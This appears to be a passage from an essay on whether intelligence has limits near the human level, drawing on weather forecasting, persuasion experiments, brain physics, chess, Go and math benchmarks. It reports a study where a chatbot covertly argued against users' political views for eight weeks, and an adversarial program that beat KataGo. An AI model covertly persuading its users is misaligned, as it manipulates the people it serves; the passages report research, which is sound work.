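No instrument could achieve the precision in the last row, because quantum uncertainty gives every measurement a minimum error. Errors in the forecaster's equations and rounding in its calculations grow in the same way as measurement errors. The formula itself sets no upper limit, but returns diminish very quickly.

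In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. The atmosphere has motions of every size, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Errors in the small motions grow faster, then spread to larger ones. Better instruments can confine the initial errors to very small motions, but those errors grow fastest.

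An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a finite horizon. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from motions half the size of the largest ones to the largest. In a standard theory of turbulence, each time the sizes are halved, the corresponding step takes about 63% as long. A forecaster whose data are good down to half the largest size can then predict five days ahead. Halving the smallest size the instruments can measure adds 3.2 days, and the next two halvings add 2.0 and 1.3 days. The total approaches 5/(1 − 0.63), or 13.5 days, but never passes it, just as I. J. Good's machines could improve forever without gaining more than a fixed amount.

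The limit on forecasts depends on the steps getting shorter. If every step took five days, each halving would add five days to the forecast, which could be extended indefinitely. Whether the steps get shorter depends on how much energy the small motions carry. Using values he thought realistic, Lorenz estimated that individual clouds are predictable about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

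*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. People often credit the limit to Lorenz instead. His 1969 model left out important processes, as he later acknowledged, so it is more useful for illustrating the argument than for estimating the limit. In more recent simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. In another calculation, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth extended forecasts for the middle latitudes only to about 15 days.

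### Testing the limit with AI weather models

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week rule with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how small changes to the starting conditions would have altered the error. They then adjusted the conditions to reduce the error and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill for 33.

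This method can't be used to forecast because it needs to know the later weather in advance. It does show that some starting conditions keep GraphCast close to the real weather for about a month. Those conditions may be closer to the true state of the atmosphere than the original data were, or they may partly cancel GraphCast's own errors. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. Pangu-Weather's error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so at least some of GraphCast's improvement came from cancelling its own errors.

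AI weather models don't reproduce the fast growth of small errors that Lorenz described. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because their training data leave out small, quick motions. The team tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables reproduced something like the fast growth. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, did not, but their forecasts of those variables were about seven times as accurate. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, compared with only 2 days for the version that steps forward one hour at a time.

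GraphCast's errors may therefore grow slowly because its training data lack the motions that would make them grow fast. Vonich and Hakim can reply that they compared its forecasts with real weather rather than with another simulation, and they suspect that small errors affect the largest patterns only weakly. Their experiment makes a forecast horizon beyond two weeks more plausible, but the strongest evidence would be a forecast issued in advance.

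Another supposed limit on forecasting applied to only one method, though people could easily have mistaken it for a limit on every forecaster. An earlier estimate put the data needed to forecast the weather from past records alone at about 10^30 years, but AI models now do it well with about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, and there are far too many possible weather patterns for that. Neural networks instead learn how the atmosphere tends to change, including the average effect of small motions on large ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the networks can learn about one region from similar events in another.

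### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for a task to have little headroom, meaning that a superintelligence could do it only slightly better than people. The task can be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

The room for improvement in weather forecasting depends on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Most people can predict the weather five minutes from now by looking out of the window, and nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year. Between these extremes, hurricane forecasts show that there was quite a lot of room for improvement. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In November 2026, AFP reported that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as two-day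 forecasts from earlier models. If errors doubled every two days, this one-day gain would be equivalent to cutting the starting error by 29%.

In September 2026, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the same model with the centre's official forecasts, which human experts issue. Through September 6, the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better five days ahead, and their strength about as well. The comparison covers only part of one season. But the experts had decades of practice, very good data and quick feedback on every forecast, so if people were near the limit of possible accuracy anywhere, hurricane tracks would be a likely place.

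Some things remain predictable in a chaotic system however far ahead one looks. Nobody can forecast next July's weather in London day by day, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence could find statistical patterns of this sort that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics change unpredictably too, so even this kind of forecast fails.

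A mind that can act may not need a long forecast. A sailor can't predict the gusts but holds a course by correcting for each one. If errors double every two days, they grow by only 41% between corrections for someone who measures and corrects the system daily. But correcting a system takes power over it, which nobody has over a hurricane. It also takes time, since some experiments can't be hurried.

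In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but denies that they set a ceiling near human ability. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will achieve a goal. Chaos does not imply that humans are close to the best possible at this, and he argues that human forecasters are not.

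His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament about world events that began in 2011. The project's best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. If the others' 100-day forecasts had been close to the limit of possible accuracy, nobody could have beaten them at 300 days. Superforecasters also distinguished between chances of 3% and 4%, and rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5% made those forecasts less accurate.

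The success of superforecasters shows that it is possible to predict better than ordinary forecasters do, but because superforecasters are human, it doesn't show that anything could predict better than the best humans. Sotala's argument for that relies on what is known about human limits. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people who imagine how a situation will unfold usually handle about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory holds no more. Computer models can have thousands of variables, but it isn't clear how much the extra ones would help. In one of Klein's cases, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert people used two of the three and mostly relied on their political views. Sotala concludes that a small increase in complexity can bring a large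 gain in accuracy, but the case is just as consistent with most of the gain coming from the first few variables.

### Predicting people

In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues published a direct test of how well anyone can predict the course of a life. They gave 160 research teams data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. The teams had almost 13,000 variables covering the years up to age nine, and used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

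The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variation makes the typical error only 11% smaller than guessing the average for everyone (1 − √0.8 = 0.11). A simple formula with four variables did nearly as well as the best machine-learning models.

Some of the remaining error came from events that hadn't happened by age nine, such as an accident or a new teacher, which no mind could have predicted from the data. Some came from facts the interviewers never recorded, which a mind with better information could have used. The teams may also have missed patterns in the data, though the fact that so many of them did little better than a model with four variables suggests there was little more to find. The result is decent evidence that anyone using those data can predict only modestly well,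 but much weaker evidence that the same limit applies to a mind that could observe the families itself.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are relatively few real-world tasks in which human limitations matter enough for AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess. They chose forecasting and persuasion as test cases. They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple software. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

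ForecastBench, a continuing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, is relevant to the first prediction. People and AI models forecast events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, after an adjustment for difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 as a group and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

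Matching the superforecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who denied only that AI would do much better. The scores also don't show how much room for improvement is left. A perfect forecaster would score 0 if every question were completely predictable, but 0.083, about what the superforecasters got, if a third of the questions were like coin flips and the rest were completely predictable. Nobody knows the true share of unpredictable questions, so the best evidence will be whether the models' scores level off near the superforecasters' score or keep improving.

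Hurricane tracks count against the general idea that experts are near the ceiling in forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor had elections and similar events in mind, which give forecasters much less practice. A meteorologist can check a forecast every day against the same kinds of measurement, while countries hold few elections and each is different. Sotala cites a survey of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts mostly don't. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to feedback. Poor human performance in those jobs could therefore mean either that the job is nearly impossible or that nobody has had a proper chance to learn it. Only in the second case would a machine that could learn from millions of past cases have much to gain.

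### Persuasion in experiments

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos partly protects people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If the whole brain amplifies tiny uncertainties, even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would respond, which would make precise, long-term control of a person very difficult. Ordinary persuasion requires much less control, because a persuader can adjust each message to the last reply and only has to succeed on average.

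In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows the effect of each kind of persuader compared with the control group, and AI's lead over each kind of human persuader. All the human persuaders competed for cash bonuses.

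| Persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each in their careers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for 8 hours | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
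| Elite debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. The coaching tool let them question the AI, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Even so, the highest estimate for any debater was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

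People are clearly not at the ceiling for persuasion, but AI's lead comes largely from how much it writes and how fast. An uncoached debater wrote about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, so quantity seems to matter more than accuracy.

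AI's advantage here thus seems to be speed, with no sign that it understands people better than a champion debater does. A team of people with a library of prepared facts might close part of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with people who have teams and tools, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test such a team. Speed is still an advantage when one system can hold millions of conversations at once.

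The last experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation with the AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Donating part of a bonus comes closer to acting against one's own interests, but not very close. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such tests because people often give to charity willingly. So the experiments refute a broad claim that people are near the ceiling in persuasion, but they barely test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction.

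After 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An earlier experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, remained after one month, which suggests that the effect fades steadily.

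### Persuasion outside experiments

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for such influence in the American midterm elections and found hardly any. Experiments pay people to listen, whereas in one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. If the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 12.9 points, the average voter on the campaign's list would have moved by about 0.2 points.

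Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because many things move elections and AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations with AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The low reply rate is better evidence, since it shows where the persuasion failed. This constraint is external, because a cleverer argument has no effect if nobody reads it.

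A chatbot that people use every day already has their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether such a chatbot could use that attention to change people's political views. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

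The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The chatbot could make its hidden arguments only when the subject came up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. A chatbot that kept raising the subject would get more chances to argue, but its users could notice and switch to another one. Even a one-point shift across a whole electorate could decide a close election.

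## What brains, games and tests show about room above humans

Humans are, by most measures, the most intelligent animals on Earth. That could mean that brains can't get much better, or only that evolution hasn't improved them further. Brain anatomy suggests a nearby limit on what neurons can do, but not necessarily on intelligence in general.

### Why brains don't simply get bigger

In 2011 the science journalist Douglas Fox asked in *The Limits of Intelligence*, a Scientific American article, whether physics prevents brains from becoming much more powerful. Size alone isn't enough. A cow's brain is well over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow isn't any cleverer. This is partly because a larger body has more skin to feel and more muscle to control, and partly because of the brain's wiring.

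In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which can each connect to more of the others. Larger neurons can't pack as tightly, so their axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, have to be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed.

If a brain became twice as wide, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. If signal speed rises with the square root of axon width, the axons would have to be four times as wide. Each axon would also be twice as long, so it would use eight times as much energy and fill 32 times as much space, while the brain would have only eight times the volume.

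As brains get larger, signals take longer to cross them, and each neuron connects to a smaller share of the rest. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, with many connections within each area and few between areas. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks much of this specialisation is a way of coping with size, not a sign of greater intelligence. These compromises save wiring, but it still takes up a growing share of the brain.

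Primates partly escaped the problem. In 2007 Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most neurons in the primate cortex, the brain's outer layer, hardly grow as brains get larger. Doubling a brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons in primates but adds only 60% in rodents. At that rate, a rodent needs a brain 30 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons.

Where neurons are in the brain also matters. In 2014 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times as many as in a human's. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the elephant's cortex had only a third as many neurons as ours.

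Noise limits how much neurons can shrink to avoid the problems of large ones. Neurons send signals by opening ion channels, valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat opens and closes these valves at random, so a neuron has to rely on large numbers of them. Stiffer valves would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open.

A thin axon has few valves. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in axons about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one valve opening by accident can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100 a second.

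Laughlin concluded that these axons are close to the physical limit, but he doubted that brains have a hard ceiling like the speed of light. He thought it more likely that each further increase in resources brings a smaller gain. Human brains also differ in how well they use the same parts. Fox describes a study of 29 people in which those with the fastest communication between brain areas had the best working memory. The sample is small, but if the pattern is real, most people are some way below what a human brain can do.

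Fox gives another reason to suspect a limit. According to the biologist Gerhard Roth, honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look nothing alike, yet their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. When evolution reaches the same solution several times, there may be little left to improve. But these circuits are all made of neurons, so we can learn from their similarity about good ways to use neurons, but very little about other materials.

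### Which limits computers share

Unlike a human brain, a computer doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, live on food or grow from a single cell. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Signals can cross a computer millions of times as fast as they cross a brain of the same size.

Noise affects chips as well as neurons. Fox expected that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres, the random presence or absence of a single boron atom would make them unreliable. Chipmakers add boron to silicon to control how it conducts. They have since reduced the problem with fin-shaped transistors, which need little or no boron in the part that switches. Evolution can't easily make a change like that, because every intermediate version has to be a working animal.

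The energy used for communication is harder to avoid. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex spends about 0.1 watts on computing and 3.5 watts on communication. In chips from around 2010, fetching a number from main memory took more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying two numbers. Large brains and large computers both work best when their parts can do most of their work without exchanging information. The need for communication makes some tasks hard to speed up, but it does not set a limit just above the human level.

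Researchers disagree about how close the brain is to the limit of energy efficiency. One comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Brain Efficiency* explains why this might matter. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows in practice, chips could match it and go on improving for perhaps two decades at current rates. If it is already near the limit, they would have much less room to improve. Another comment objects that energy isn't the main constraint on AI. Efficiency affects the cost of superhuman thinking more than its feasibility, since a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts as the brain does.

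### How far chess engines are above champions

We can't learn from anatomy how much better than humans a mind could be at any particular task, but in games we can compare people with players that are already better.

Magnus Carlsen led the human chess rankings in December 2026 with 2804 Elo points and was the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). The best chess programs, or engines, have ratings of around 3800 to 4100 on their own lists. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between engines, warns that these are not realistic human ratings. Engines now play almost entirely against each other, so their scale is not firmly tied to the human one, and subtracting Carlsen's rating from theirs does not give a reliable measure of the gap.

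Handicap games give rougher but more direct evidence. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, who started each with an advantage, such as an extra pawn. Komodo still won 2.5 to 1.5. Engines have improved a lot since then, and the developers of Stockfish, the leading engine, report that it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

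The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, takes chess as a sign that intelligence has a limit. He writes that the top engines' improvement slowed near an asymptote somewhere above 3,500 points. That figure doesn't mean much by itself, because each rating list has its own arbitrary zero. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives the leading engine 4,101 points in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting places, and 3,829 in another variant.

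A better way to look for a slowdown is to see whether new versions still beat old ones. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish 16, from June 2023, has 3811 points and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, has 3905. That is about 29 points a year, not far below the average of 37.6 that Thompson, Ge and Manso found for 1957 to 2019. The latest release also gained the most, with 30 points over Stockfish 18. (Its developers measured a gain of up to 44.)

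However, the top ten engines in Fischer random chess are within 58 points of each other. This could be because they are approaching the same limit, but it could also be because they use similar methods. Stockfish's developers, for instance, train its neural network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

### Close in results, far apart in moves

We know exactly what perfect play is in some chess positions. An endgame tablebase, which programmers compute by working backwards from the end of the game, lists the best result each side can force in every position with only a few pieces. Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins in them take more than 500 moves.

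*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses chess tablebases to study human mistakes. It counts a move as an error if the move worsens the result the player could have forced. Amateurs often make such errors, and even the best players make a noticeable number. Humans therefore have room to improve even with very few pieces on the board. They probably have more with all 32, but tablebases can't measure it because they cover only about one in 10^30 legal positions.

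Draughts (checkers in America) shows that people can sometimes come close to perfect play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, its greatest human player, lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years.

Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, but most experts think it is. If so, a perfect player could beat an engine only if the engine made a move that turned a draw into a loss. The table shows how far below a perfect player an engine would be rated if it drew a given share of their games and lost the rest.

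| Games drawn | Expected score | Rating gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 49.5% | 3 points |
| 90% | 45% | 35 points |
| 50% | 25% | 191 points |

From the normal starting position, the best chess engines draw nearly all their games with each other. If they could draw nine games in ten against a perfect player, they would be within 35 points of the highest rating anyone could earn against them. But a draw doesn't show how well either side played. One player might have understood the whole game while the other made mistakes that were never bad enough to lose.

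Stockfish 16 and Stockfish 19 are both far better than any human, and they might draw nearly every game from the usual starting position. Lopsided positions reveal more of the difference between them. Pohl uses openings that give White a large advantage, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. Black won only 40 of his 27,000 games. When the two versions played each other, Stockfish 19 won about 68% of its games as White, and Stockfish 16 won about 15% of its games as White from the same positions.

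Top engines also make mistakes that we can identify. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela missed after examining 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on a tempting capture and 7.4% on the winning check. Stockfish found the checkmate, but only after about 500 million positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela sometimes gives different evaluations to logically equivalent positions, so at least one of the evaluations must be wrong.

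The same work shows that a chess engine can improve a great deal without running faster, because better evaluation of positions reduces the number it needs to search. To match Leela at 400 positions a move, Stockfish needed about 81,000 with its neural network and 4.1 million with an older set of hand-written rules.

"Perfect" play could mean getting the best possible results against perfect opponents or against real ones. In a drawn position, a player who only avoids errors has no reason to prefer a move that is difficult for the opponent to an easy one, as long as both keep the draw. Against humans, such a player could win fewer games than Stockfish, which tends to choose moves that keep up the pressure. Engines could therefore be near one of these limits but far from the other.

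### The distance to perfect play in Go

In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. The next year, a new version called AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had beaten Lee. The limit of skill in Go is therefore well above both the best human and the first program to pass him.

Go shows the gap between top humans and perfect play more concretely than chess does, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Before programs overtook them, professionals often guessed that a champion would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and won.

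If the old guesses were right, programs have already covered about half or more of the distance from champions to perfect play. But the professionals had never seen perfect play and could easily have been too optimistic. Go has been fully solved only on very small boards, such as five by five. Ke's one game at two stones is also weak evidence of how many he would have needed.

Programs this strong can still have large gaps in their ability. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program, and it won more than 97% of their games. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of stones and then surround KataGo's stones in turn, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who would have had almost no chance in an ordinary game, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on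 KataGo. So a program can play far better than humans on average and still lose to one of them, which is a problem for any strict ranking of minds.

Games are also unusually easy to practise. The rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours. Nobody can practise a scientific career or a peace negotiation that way, so the room above humans in Go and chess is poor evidence about how quickly a machine could exceed people in such work. It does refute the idea that centuries of competition are enough to bring people close to the best possible performance.

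### When a test runs out of questions

Tests of knowledge and reasoning have a ceiling that games lack, because nobody can score more than 100%. FrontierMath, a set of original math problems from Epoch AI, was meant to keep scores well below that ceiling for years. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the first version in 2024, and leading AI models solved less than 2% of it. In 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, often by doing a few weeks of research and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer could check.

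The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

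Some of that rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62% on the original 50 problems.

An error like this can look just like a limit on ability. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch had earlier allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and estimated that another 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. By June 2026, the models had improved and the test had also changed, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

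OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an intermediate model, show no sign of this. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though with so few problems the difference could easily be chance.

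The near-perfect score means that Tier 4 can no longer measure progress. Epoch keeps 41 of the remaining 43 problems private, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 right answers out of 41. Even a much better model than Astra could gain only one more. Scores will therefore level off whether mathematical ability stops growing or grows faster. Telling these apart requires questions that models still get wrong.

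Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. An AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. With a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

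Astra was almost perfect on one test and close to zero on another in the same month. The low score partly reflects the rules, since writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical writing, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets, which raised Astra's total only from two problems to five, while the total cost rose from roughly $20,000 to more than $220,000.

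The number then rose much faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month. Mowshowitz writes that, for this release, an unreleased model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and produced 372 groups of results. The list includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so the 17 are not a score for any one model. But they show that the ability to solve hard mathematical problems kept growing after Tier 4 no longer measured the growth.

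Announced solutions can mislead in the other direction. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which presents the new test, that companies usually publish successes without the failures, the cost or the amount of human help. OpenAI's release is better than most because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. The model solved about 9% of them, though this rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose.

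Open problems, unlike those in Tier 4, can also show whether a model can do mathematics that no person has managed. People already knew the answers to every Tier 4 problem, so a perfect score showed only that a model could match many specialists in their own fields. Some of the open problems may have stayed open because few people worked on them, but Bloom left out the obscure ones, and experts had tried hard to solve many of the rest.

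A test score can depend on how the test is run as well as on its questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that it scored only 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test. Someone who saw only the lower score could mistake a problem with that software for a limit on the model.

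Mathematics shares one of chess's advantages, since an answer is right or wrong and a model can learn from the result. This helps people too, and the survey of professions cited in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* ranks mathematicians with chess masters as real experts. If the human level were a natural ceiling, we would most expect people to have reached it in these fields, but machines have surpassed the best people in both.

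## Whether a higher mind could be understood by a lower one

People who lose to a machine at chess or mathematics may still be able to understand how it won. Checking a result means confirming that it is right, following it means seeing why it is right well enough to use the idea elsewhere, and finding it means coming up with it. Most people can check with pencil and paper that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Many can also follow the quick way to find these factors, which is to write 8,051 as 90² − 7² and therefore as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but far fewer would notice this on their own.

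A mind could be much better than ours at discovering things and still be able to teach us everything it discovered. The physicist David Deutsch thinks we could understand anything that any possible mind discovered. Others suspect that we could never understand some ideas, however patiently a cleverer being explained them.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, minds that can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Half of his case is about hardware. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reasons that all thinking is computation and that the human brain is a universal computer. A brain can therefore think anything an artificial mind can, unless it is too slow or runs out of memory,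 and technology can make up for both. Writing has extended human memory for thousands of years, and whatever makes computers faster could eventually make brains faster.

The other half is about software. Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations, and he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that there is basically one way to do this, by making guesses and criticising them. He believes that humans acquired this ability in a jump, which he compares to one in the history of numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write every whole number.

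If both halves of the argument are right, an AI could be faster than us or have more memory, but it couldn't be a higher kind of mind. Deutsch expects AI only to automate more of the kind of thinking people already do. He writes that artificial scientists and philosophers will never use a concept that humans are inherently incapable of understanding.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an argument Deutsch made partly against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can help us as pencil and paper already do. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then part of the world can't be explained, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".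 He argues that people who accept a realm only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone, which explained the seasons by a goddess's yearly trip to the underworld.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked what could prove this view wrong. Deutsch said that no experiment could, since it is a philosophical theory, but that anyone who calls a problem insoluble should explain why. Mathematicians can do so for undecidable statements, because they can prove that no method settles them all. He thought we could understand even a law of physics that contained an undecidable function, since we could write the function down and study its properties, although we couldn't always calculate its value.

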